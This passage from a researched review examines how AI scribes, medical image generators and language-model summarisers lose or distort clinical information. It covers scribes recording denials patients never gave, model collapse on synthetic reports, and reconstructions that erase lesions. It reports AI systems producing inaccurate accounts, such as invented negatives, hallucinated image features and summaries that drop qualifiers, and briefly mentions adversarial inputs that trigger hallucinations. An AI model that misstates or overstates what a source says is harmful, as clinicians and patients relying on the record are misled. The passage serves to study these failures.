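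The scribes may have paired the clinician's English question with the patient's "no". A human note-taker who spoke only English would probably have done the same. The clinician is unlikely to catch this error when reviewing the note, because they asked the full question and heard a "no".

In another scene, the patient reported poor hearing and a ringing in the right ear, but the interpreter passed on only the ringing. Scribe B left out the poor hearing. Scribe A wrote that there were "no other hearing problems", which nobody had said.

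A note that falsely says a patient denied a symptom does more damage than a note that leaves the symptom out. Suppose 60% of patients with a bleeding ulcer report black stools when asked, compared with 5% of patients without one (both figures are invented). A real denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, and lowers a 20% suspicion of an ulcer to about 10%. A doctor who believes a false denial would lower the suspicion just as much, with no evidence for doing so. If the note did not mention black stools, the suspicion would stay at 20%, and the next doctor might ask about them.

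Scribe A repeated 8 of the 10 errors in the patient's words, and the other scribe repeated all 10. Of the 10 errors in the clinician's words, they repeated only 3 and 2, respectively. The scribes could hear the clinician's original English, which may explain part of the difference. It doesn't explain all of it, because scribe A sometimes recovered what the patient had said in Spanish, such as a mention of wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

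A note can also mislead when it accurately records what the clinician said. In one scene, the clinician recommended two tablets of extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, the interpreter said every four, and both notes recorded six. Rabotin and colleagues counted this as an error that did not spread, but the patient had been told to take 50% more of the drug than the clinician recommended, and neither note showed this.

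The percentages are rough because the test included only 20 scripted errors. They also count the unsupported denials as repeated interpreter errors, and treating those as a separate kind of mistake lowers the rates to 45% and 55%. The researchers ran the test in August 2025, and the vendors may have changed their products since.

Omissions are hard to find afterwards because, as Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety*, a note does not show what is missing from it. Language models also have trouble finding them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit, tested eight ways of using a language model to check notes against transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a correct note from a copy with added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when the copy had something missing.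 They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note.

### What doctors change before they sign

The main safeguard is the doctor's review. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports editing data for 960 of those notes. Doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The amount of editing varied widely, with one doctor changing 1.9% of words on average and another 69.3%.

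The doctors also rated 356 drafts and found no significant error in 94.7% of them, so light editing is not necessarily careless. But an error counted as significant only if it risked serious harm, and the doctors had no concerns at all about 68% of the drafts. The errors they rated as less than significant included wrongly stating that a patient was on methadone and listing a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. Entries like these can easily be copied into later notes.

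The other 19 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes would contain such an error. Taylor does not report how many of the 19 errors the doctors corrected before signing. The doctors rated notes on their own patients, typically about four hours after the visit and without comparing them to a transcript, so they may not have noticed when a note omitted something they had also forgotten.

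Clinicians edited less in a 16-week trial at an Australian outpatient service. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that they accepted an average of 58% of the scribe's outputs unchanged.

When doctors do edit AI drafts, they restore some of the doubt. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes in 62,811 note sections, counting hedging terms such as "likely" and "maybe" in the passages that doctors had reworded. Doctors added hedging to 4,803 sections where the original wording had none, and removed it completely from 3,135. Their most common substitution was to replace "likely" with "possibly".

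This suggests that drafts often sound more certain than the doctor is. But about 90% of the sections had no edit of this kind, and the researchers did not check the notes against recordings, so it is unclear how many of those sections also sounded too certain. A doctor who signs a draft without editing it adopts the draft's level of certainty.

Unedited AI drafts also score lower than notes written by clinicians. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were AI-written, scored them on ten qualities, for a maximum of 50 points. The human notes scored higher in all five cases, and the largest difference was in thoroughness.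 The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the scribes' notes scored 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026).

The recordings were deliberately varied. According to NEJM Clinician, speakers had accents in two visits and wore masks in one, and one recording had background noise. The Hospitalist reports that noise and masks widened the gap. It also quotes Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow who was not involved, who notes that the study did not test drafts after a clinician had edited them, though the edited version is what normally enters the record. The clinicians also wrote their notes outside a working clinic, so everyday human notes may be worse than those in the study.

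Doctors' own notes also contain unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's comparison in which raters found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that the kind of error matters as well as the number, because AI scribes' mistakes may be more uniform than people's and harder to notice.

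### Copying, coding and the next summary

Doctors copied old text into new notes long before AI scribes existed, and scribes may reduce the habit. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 emergency departments in one health system and found copied content in 9.4% of AI-assisted notes and 18.3% of the others. Doctors chose when to use the scribe, so the two groups of notes may have differed in other ways. The researchers measured how much old text entered each note, but they did not check whether the notes were accurate or measure how often later notes copied a scribe's text.

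An accurate note can still leave out information that a later doctor needs. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026), a paper from a company that reviews hospital documentation, gives the example of a woman who takes oral contraceptives and develops a blood clot in her lung after a long flight. A scribe might record only the diagnosis and the start of treatment. A doctor deciding how long to continue the treatment would also want to know about the flight and the contraceptives, because a clot with a temporary cause is less likely to return.

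Billing could add to the pressure to state diagnoses as certain. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* describes how companies increasingly market scribes as a way to raise revenue through more intensive coding. These companies have a reason to favour firm diagnoses that fit a billing code over hedged ones.

There are few direct tests of what happens when another model reads an AI-written note. The closest is *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026), which inserted AI-written material into the records of 300 hospital admissions from before language models wrote notes, then asked other models to summarise each stay.

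In the first experiment, the researchers added AI summaries of earlier notes to the record. When these made up half the record, another model rated the final summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the researchers added the same amount of copied human text. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model. Having an AI reword the copied notes had no clear effect, so the difference came from what the AI summaries contained.

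In the second experiment, the researchers added a possible diagnosis that the original record did not mention. Their main test model repeated 24.6% of the added diagnoses that often occur with the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the common pairings and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the rare ones. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital that relied on them would not have noticed the repeated diagnoses.

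The models almost always kept "possible" or a similar hedge, and turned an added diagnosis into a confirmed one in at most 0.6% of cases, which is better than the penicillin example would suggest. However, their prompts explicitly instructed them to keep every hedge, and a real product's prompts may not. Hedged diagnoses could also still cause harm. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the added diagnoses and judged 14 truly unsupported. Seven of those had reached a summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment.

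Leaving out the added diagnoses was the right result in this experiment, but it does not show that the models had checked them. A model that drops most possibilities mentioned only once may also drop a correct one. Liu and colleagues tested open models that they could run locally, not the strongest commercial ones.

Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a test in which researchers added one invented recommendation to real discharge summaries and gave them to nine language models. In one summary, the false advice was for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance. The result suggests that models often accept a statement because it appears in a clinical note, although the false advice in this test did not come from a scribe.

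Neither study measured diagnosis, and no published work appears to show how often notes written by a deployed scribe cause a diagnostic model to make a mistake. Sorin and Klang call for studies that follow errors from the visit through later notes, orders and AI summaries.

### Why models trained on their own output lose rare cases

Developers also train new medical models on hospital records, so an AI scribe's text can influence models that have no contact with the patient. The extreme form of this problem is *model collapse*, in which models gradually get worse as each generation trains on the previous one's output.

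A bell curve shows how it works. Suppose a program measures blood pressure in 100 patients and fits a bell curve by calculating their mean and variance. It then draws 100 imaginary patients from that curve, fits a new curve to them, and repeats the process. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the sample's mean lies closer to its members than the true mean does, the result is slightly too small on average:

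expected new variance = ((n − 1) / n) × old variance

With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 generations. In the original distribution, about 1 patient in 740 has a reading more than three standard deviations above the mean. With 37% of the variance left, and if the mean has not moved, about 1 in 3 million has a reading that high.

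The 37% is an average over many runs, including a few in which the variance grows and raises the average. A typical run keeps only about 13% of the original variance. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would remove the bias from each step, but a typical run would still shrink to about 36% because the chance errors compound across generations. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 imaginary patients per generation, the expected variance after 100 generations is still 99% of the original.

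Rare categories can disappear in a single step. If 1% of X-ray reports mention a collapsed lung, a random sample of 100 reports has a 37% chance of including none. A model trained only on a sample with none would not learn to mention a collapsed lung, and neither would later models trained only on its output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to this progressive loss of information about the real data. The data processing inequality implies that later models cannot recover the lost information without new patient data.

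### Training on synthetic medical reports

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this on medical data. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 216,307 real chest X-ray reports and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on the synthetic reports alone, and continued this way for four generations. Because they used a fresh copy each time, any decline came from the data, not from training one model repeatedly.

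The reports' vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. By the fourth generation, common conditions such as pneumonia still appeared in the reports, but masses, nodules and fractures were absent from the sample the researchers examined. In a separate test on 790 clinical notes, the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

Access to real images did not prevent the decline. The researchers trained another model to write reports on 9,781 real chest X-rays, but after the first round they used the previous generation's reports as the correct answers. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. *False reassurance*, meaning reports of "no acute findings" for X-rays that showed a critical problem, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

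The paper is inconsistent on some details. In one passage, the model's detection of collapsed lungs falls from 82% to 30%, but in another the model reports a collapsed lung in 95.2% of all images. An overall safety score falls by 55% in one passage and 70% in another. The general decline appears in every experiment, but the exact figures may be unreliable.

The models also became more confident as they got worse. *Perplexity* measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. After four generations of purely synthetic training on a smaller set of X-ray reports, perplexity was 1.08 on the model's own output and 211.5 on real reports. To a developer who tested it only on text like its training data, the model would have seemed to work well.

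He and colleagues tried three remedies on this smaller set: mixing in real reports, adding more synthetic ones, and filtering. The filter kept the synthetic reports most similar to real ones and favoured unusual real reports, to protect rare findings. Before the model was trained on any synthetic reports, its perplexity on real reports was about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports after four generations |
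|---|---|
| Synthetic only, 5,000 reports | 211.5 |
| Synthetic only, growing to 25,000 reports | 346.6 |
| 25% real | 8.2 |
| 25% real, with filtering | 8.1 |
| 50% real | 6.8 |
| 75% real | 6.2 |

Adding real reports helped most, and even 25% made a very large difference. Adding more synthetic reports did not help. The paper concludes that it made things worse, but this is uncertain because the figure of 211.5 had a spread of plus or minus 209. Filtering hardly changed perplexity but increased variety. With 25% real data, the model used 93 different words with filtering and 43 without. Both vocabularies are tiny for a radiology report, so a model can recover most of its ability to predict real text and still write almost only stock phrases.

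Two physicians also edited 100 synthetic discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. They had to change 56.8% of the text from the first model, which was trained on real summaries, and 87.6% of the text by the third and fourth generations. Even the first model's summaries were therefore poor, and a stronger model might decline more slowly.

### When real records stay in the training data

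Training on synthetic text alone is an extreme case, because hospitals keep their old records when a scribe writes new ones. He et al. acknowledge that they studied an accelerated version of the problem. Gerstgrasser et al. (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse no longer occurred when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing them.

The bell curve shows why this makes such a difference. Suppose the program keeps the original 100 patients and adds each new batch of imaginary ones to the pool. The newest batch makes up a smaller and smaller share of the data, and the expected variance changes by a factor of

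1 − 1/(nk²)

at the kth fit. With n = 100, the first fit loses 1% of the variance, the second 0.25% and the third 0.11%. These losses shrink so quickly that about 98% of the variance remains however many generations follow.

*Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even without collapse, accumulation can add so much synthetic data that the final model performs worse than one trained on the real data alone. It proposes weighting real and synthetic data differently, and describes research in which collapse did not occur as long as the synthetic share stayed small. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* describes another approach, adding new real data in every generation. In medicine, this has the further advantage of covering new diseases and treatments, which are missing from old records.

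A scribe's notes differ from the synthetic data in all these experiments because each note starts from a new conversation with a real patient. Suppose 10% of patients mention a symptom and the scribe omits it from a fifth of their notes. The symptom will then appear in the records of 8% of patients. If the next scribe omits it at the same rate, the figure will stay at 8%, because that scribe also works from conversations with patients. The figure would fall further only if training on the incomplete notes made the next scribe omit the symptom more often. A steady bias therefore seems more likely than collapse, but it can still mislead a diagnostic model, and collecting more notes would not correct it.

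The remedies that worked also require developers to know which records are real. He and colleagues want hospitals to tag AI-generated content permanently and to set a minimum share of verified human-written records for training. A basic tag is feasible, since the health system that Kashiouris and colleagues studied already recorded which notes a scribe had helped to write. But a doctor may have rewritten most of one note and signed another unread, and if tags apply to whole notes, both would carry the same one.

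## Can a diagnosis rest on a medical image that a model generated?

Models now produce some of the images and notes in a patient's record. Whether a diagnosis can rest on such an image depends on what the clinician is looking for. Tests support using generated images to plan X-ray radiotherapy for many patients, but there is much less evidence that these images preserve small or rare lesions.

### What the scanner measures and what the model fills in

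An MRI scanner builds an image from many measurements, each recording how strongly one pattern of stripes contributes to the image. *Reconstruction* models predict the image a full scan would have produced, so the scanner can skip three quarters or more of these measurements.

*Translation* models turn one type of scan into another. Radiotherapy planners use CT scans to calculate doses because CT measures how strongly each tissue absorbs X-rays. A model can predict a *synthetic CT* from an MRI. The organ shapes then come from the measured MRI, but the absorption values are predictions. Bone and air both look dark on most MRI scans, so the model has to tell them apart partly by where they usually occur.

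*Virtual staining* replaces the dyes that make cells visible under a microscope. The microscope records the natural glow of undyed tissue, or how the tissue delays light, and a model predicts what the dye would have shown.

### The benefits

Faster scans are easier for patients and leave less time for movement to blur the image. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a review of 263 studies, describes a comparison of a two-minute brain scan with a ten-minute one. Two radiologists agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 of 66 cases and saw less motion blur in the fast scans. In the remaining case, a tiny spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The model may not have caused this, because the fast scan also used thicker slices.

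A synthetic CT can spare the patient a CT scan and its radiation. *Synthetic CT imaging for pelvic and abdominal MR‐only radiotherapy* compared doses calculated from synthetic and conventional CT images. In the pelvis, 98.8% of the differences were below 2%, and 17 of 20 patients had no difference above 2%. Several hospitals use synthetic CT routinely, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*.

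Virtual staining saves time and leaves the tissue available for other tests, which matters when a biopsy is small. In *Artificial intelligence assisted multi-model pathological diagnosis of breast cancer*, five experts rated the quality of 18 pairs of virtual and real stains, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The test was small and did not check whether both stains led to the same diagnosis. *Autofluorescence Virtual Staining System for H&E Histology and Multiplex Immunofluorescence* cites earlier studies in which pathologists could grade fatty liver disease and prostate cancer from virtual stains.

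### How a training set can add or remove a tumour

Developers often train an image generator against a second network, the *discriminator*, which learns to tell generated images from real ones in a target set. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. If no image in the target set contains a tumour, the discriminator can use any tumour to identify an image as generated, so training pushes the generator to remove tumours. If every image in the set contains a tumour, training pushes the generator to add tumours to images of healthy patients.

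*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed this with simulated brain scans. The researchers used models to translate one type of MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1). They varied the share of tumour images in the target set from 0% to 100% in eleven steps and trained three types of model at each step. They then translated 300 new scans, 53% of which showed tumours, and used a classifier with 80% accuracy in place of a doctor.

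The effect was strongest in CycleGAN, which learns from unmatched collections of images. Tumours always appeared in half of its FLAIR training images, but the classifier labelled more of its output as tumours when more of the target set showed them. Models that learned from matched pairs of scans were more stable. The most consistent type had no discriminator and minimised the error at each pixel, but even it failed to reproduce tumours when its training set contained none.

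Cohen and colleagues chose extreme training sets to make the problem visible, and advised against interpreting translated images without a way to verify them. Developers have since moved away from the riskiest setup, at least for synthetic CT. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) covers an international competition in which all 25 analysed entries learned from matched scans of the same patients.

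Even a model trained on matched pairs can erase signs of a rare disease. Suppose a fast scan picks up a faint signal that is four times as likely in a patient with a small stroke as in one without, and 1% of the training scans show such a stroke. The signal raises the probability of a stroke to only about 4%, so a model that outputs the most likely image will draw healthy tissue. A doctor who knows that the patient has just lost the use of one arm might start from a 50% probability of stroke, which the same signal would raise to 80%. But the doctor sees only the healthy-looking image, which contains no trace of the signal.

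### Tests in which a second model reads the image

Some results are reassuring. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) ran diagnostic and segmentation models on reconstructed chest X-rays and brain tumour scans, and found that overall performance was largely the same as on the original images. But brain tumours are often large and easy to see. Mai and colleagues describe the tumours in another widely used dataset as close to the easiest test of whether a reconstruction preserves a lesion.

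Small injuries are harder to preserve. Morshuis, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Detail*, ran an injury detector on knee scans that models had reconstructed from sparse measurements. The reconstructions were often too smooth, which hid injuries such as thinned cartilage or a severe ligament sprain. The researchers then generated alternative images that matched the same measurements but differed as much as possible where injuries were likely. With three of these images per scan, the detector found more real injuries than with three ordinary reconstructions, and its average precision was similar or better. If an alternative image shows a sprain, the scan has not ruled one out, although the patient may not have one.

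The competition provides a much larger test of synthetic CT, with data from 2,362 patients at five European centres. The organisers ran the same segmentation program on the synthetic and real CTs and measured how well the organ outlines overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated radiation doses on both and counted the points where the doses agreed to within 2% and 2 mm. The table shows four of the twelve entries that worked from MRI, and a crude baseline that treats the whole body as water. CT brightness is in Hounsfield units, a scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0.

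| Synthetic CT | Average brightness error | Organ overlap | X-ray dose agreement | Proton dose agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KoalAI (ranked first) | 65 | 0.78 | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| BreizhCT (third) | 67 | 0.74 | 98.9% | 82.2% |
| MixCT (fourth) | 68 | 0.79 | 98.2% | 81.9% |
| imi-graz (last) | 146 | 0.45 | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Body treated as water | 309 | 0.01 | 78.1% | 59.6% |

The image from imi-graz had less than half the brightness error of the water baseline but gave worse proton doses. Protons stop at a depth that depends on everything they pass through, so an error at the edge of a bone or an air pocket can shift the dose further along the beam. The water baseline also agreed with the real CT on 78% of the X-ray dose points even though it showed no organs, so a fairly high dose score does not mean a doctor could diagnose a patient from the image.

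Results were better when the model had to infer less. Entries in the competition's other task started from cone-beam CT, a lower-quality scan that already measures X-ray absorption. The best of these reached an organ overlap of 0.86, with dose agreement of 99.3% for X-rays and 88.6% for protons.

The overlap scores for the MRI task may be somewhat inflated, because the three top-ranked teams trained their models with the same segmentation program or a network derived from it. A hospital that uses different segmentation software might see less agreement.

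Patients with unusual anatomy are a particular concern. *Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy* (Lee, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 synthetic CTs made during a hospital trial and found errors at the boundaries of bone, air and soft tissue in 16. In the examples shown, these errors reduced the calculated dose coverage of the tumour, though doctors had planned the actual treatments on real CTs. Five of the patients had undergone surgery before, and in two of them the software labelled surgical mesh as bone and the bone beside it as air. In another case, a badly placed receiver coil caused the synthetic CT to show parts of the skin and skull as air, although the MRI looked acceptable. The software was an older type that compares patients with an atlas of normal anatomy, so newer models may have a different error rate.

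Tests of virtual staining suggest that a capable diagnostic model may do better without it. In *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications*, Sengupta, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different sizes to tell drug-treated cancer cells from untreated ones. Virtual stains helped the smallest networks, but the larger ones were more accurate with the original unstained images. This fits the data processing inequality, since a virtual stain can make the information in the original image easier to use but cannot add information about the cell.

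Images that are easier to interpret can help people too. *Attention-guided and MIL-constrained CycleGAN for high-fidelity virtual p16 and Ki-67 staining* reports that two pathologists graded precancerous changes in the cervix with 68% accuracy from an ordinary stain, and 75% when they also saw virtual stains for two proteins. Because a model derived the virtual stains from the ordinary one, a pathologist who treated them as additional laboratory tests would count the same evidence twice.

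### Why a good average score can hide a missed lesion

Developers commonly judge a reconstruction by its *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which rises as the average squared error falls. Mai and colleagues calculated how far the score would drop if a model erased a lesion:

drop in PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 + f(r − 1)) decibels

where f is the lesion's share of the brain's volume and r is how many times larger the squared error is inside the lesion than elsewhere. A small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about 6 mm across, takes up 0.007% of a 1.4-litre brain. Even if the error there is 100 times larger, PSNR falls by only 0.03 decibels. For comparison, the four best MRI entries in the synthetic CT competition differed by 0.4 decibels.

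This calculation shows that the score can miss an erased stroke. It does not show how often models erase strokes, and few studies could. Mai and colleagues found that only 18 of 263 studies recorded both an image-quality score and a human reader's assessment of the same data, although they counted mostly from titles and abstracts and may have missed some. None of the studies used a public dataset designed around recent strokes or brain haemorrhages, and testing a model on scans without such lesions cannot show whether it erases them.

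Human readers can miss the errors too. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) explains that invented detail lacks the familiar look of older scanner faults, such as streaks and distortions. In *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues deliberately made faulty virtual stains with poorly trained models. Three pathologists accepted some of the realistic-looking ones without a real stain for comparison. In one lung transplant case, a faulty image looked well stained but lacked many of the immune cells that indicated rejection, so a pathologist could have concluded that the patient was not rejecting the organ.

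### Checking an image against the raw measurements

A reconstruction program can calculate what the scanner would have measured if the generated image were correct, and compare this with what it did measure. If x is the image, y the raw data and A the calculation that turns an image into measurements, the relative mismatch is

‖Ax − y‖ / ‖y‖

where the bars denote the overall size of a set of numbers. A large mismatch means that the image contradicts the scan. A small one is weaker evidence, because many images can fit the same sparse data. Suppose a scanner measured only the sum of two neighbouring points and got 10. An image with the values 5 and 5 would pass the check, and so would one with 1 and 9, even if the 9 represents a lesion.

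The check therefore cannot detect a lesion that a model has added or removed entirely within the unmeasured part of the image. The faster the scan, the larger that part is. Morshuis and colleagues used this limitation to create their alternative knee images, all of which agreed with the raw data. Outside researchers often cannot run even this limited check, because commercial scanners generally do not export the raw data it requires.

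The measurements also contain noise. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) found that invisibly small changes to the input could make reconstruction models invent features. The researchers searched for harmful changes, so ordinary noise would presumably cause such errors less often.

For virtual stains, Huang and colleagues built a different check called AQuA. It converts the virtual stain back into an image of the tissue's natural glow, stains that image again, and repeats the cycle. A classifier then checks the resulting series for signs of a faulty stain. It was 99.8% accurate on about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% accurate on about 2,400 lung images. These figures measure how well AQuA separates the output of well-trained models from that of poorly trained ones, so they do not show that it would detect a few invented cells in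 an otherwise good image. That is the more likely problem once a hospital has approved a model.

### Uncertainty maps and the models downstream

An *uncertainty map* shows how far each pixel of a generated image might be from its true value. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes a model that predicts a range of values for each pixel. Developers of such methods compare the ranges with complete scans and adjust them until they contain a chosen share of the true values, such as 90%. They can then make a map for a new patient without a complete scan of that patient. The paper's maps agreed well with the actual errors, and the uncertain regions often coincided with disease.

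Meeting a 90% coverage target does not guarantee that an uncertainty map will flag a particular lesion. In a slice of 256 by 256 pixels, the target allows about 6,500 pixels to fall outside their predicted ranges. A 6 mm lesion covers fewer than 30 pixels if each is 1 mm wide, so all of them could fall outside their ranges and the target could still be met. Mai and colleagues also warn that if a model is confident enough to remove a lesion, its uncertainty estimate may be low in that spot.

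Diagnostic models typically accept only an image, so an uncertainty map beside the scan has no effect on their output. Uncertainty about pixels is also hard to translate into uncertainty about a diagnosis. *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?* (Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues, 2025) found that reconstruction methods with high image-quality scores could still give variable and biased measurements of anatomy. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) notes that uncertainty ranges for single pixels do not directly show how errors affect later tasks.

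A system can still pass on the uncertainty by sampling, without changing the downstream model. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) generates 20 plausible reconstructions from one scan, has a segmentation network outline the anatomy in each, and uses the spread of the 20 resulting volumes as the uncertainty. The spread will be too small if all 20 reconstructions omit the same rare lesion. Morshuis and colleagues found that ordinary repeated sampling often produces too little variety to reveal such a lesion.

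Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024), in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, calculate a range that contains, with a chosen probability, the score a diagnostic classifier would have given the true image. If the range is too wide, the scanner takes more measurements and the program recalculates the range, so the scan runs longer only when the missing data could change the score substantially. The range covers only the uncertainty from the incomplete scan, so a classifier that would misread even a perfect image can still be wrong when the range is narrow.

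## What happens to doubt when language models summarise and relay text?

Uncertainty is easier to express in text than in an image. A radiologist can write "possible pneumonia", and a scientist can say how many patients took part in a trial. But a sentence is still grammatical without these details, and usually reads better, so a language model can remove them without any sign that something is missing.

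### One summary

In an invented example, a paper reports: "Among 62 adults with mild insomnia, those who took the drug for six weeks slept 20 minutes longer than those who took a placebo, which suggests that it may help similar patients." A model summarises this as "The drug helps people with insomnia sleep longer."

The summary drops the number of participants, their age, how severe their insomnia was, the length of treatment, the size of the effect and the word "may". It also replaces the past tense "slept", which describes what happened in one trial, with the present tense "helps", which describes what the drug does in general. Nothing in the summary is clearly false, but it no longer shows a doctor treating severe insomnia, or a second model answering a question about children, that the trial included no such patients.

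Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles. Two coders then checked the summaries and the originals for broad conclusions, defined as those that put a result in the present tense, recommended an action, or used a *generic*, which is a claim about a whole category with no number attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".

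Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows what share of the summaries of those abstracts contained one, for three versions of the request.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
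| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

The study's best-known figure is that LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those percentages are the models' rates in the table minus the 20% rate for the abstracts. Almost all the changes made the conclusions broader. With the plain request, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 abstracts and narrowed those of 3.

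Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between Claude models and the originals. This offers limited reassurance, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40% with the plain request, twice the rate of the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. The instruction roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to the way people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it more, but they did not test that explanation. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, helped more. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

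For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion (odds of 1 to 4), the rate for the models would be about 55%, which is less than three times as high. The 4.85 is pooled across models, whose individual odds ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison included no Claude models.

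### Objections to the comparison

Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening of a claim as an error, because the user had asked only for a summary, and did not check whether the broader claims were true or well supported. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and that the same scientists often generalise much further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to explain what a finding means, so some of the measured bias may just be the difference between two kinds of writing.

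The study's own examples partly support him. One abstract said that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and DeepSeek wrote "is associated". Few readers would interpret the two phrases differently. Another abstract said that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. A doctor could act on the second change, but the study counts each change as one overgeneralisation.

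The human baseline is also demanding. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that *Journal Watch* is written by experts for other experts, and that university press offices may exaggerate more. The study tried only three prompts, and an outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* thought that more work on the prompts might have improved the results.

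Grawitch's objection is strongest when the reader can open the paper. A downstream model that receives only the summary cannot recover the sample size or the trial's length, even if the broader claim was a reasonable inference. It also cannot tell a harmless change of tense from a dropped restriction.

### Newer models

The models in the table are all old now, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full test on the leading models of 2026. Grawitch tried the study's three prompts on the study itself with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they did not reliably make the same kinds of generalisation. He calls this anecdotal because it involved a single paper.

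A somewhat larger test found few distortions but many omissions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 75 questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. Neither model distorted or invented anything, although two smaller models did so in 2 and 7 answers. But GPT-5 omitted something the experts had included in 67 of its answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 68. If a dropped qualifier counts as an omission, a model can drop many qualifiers without distorting anything by this measure.

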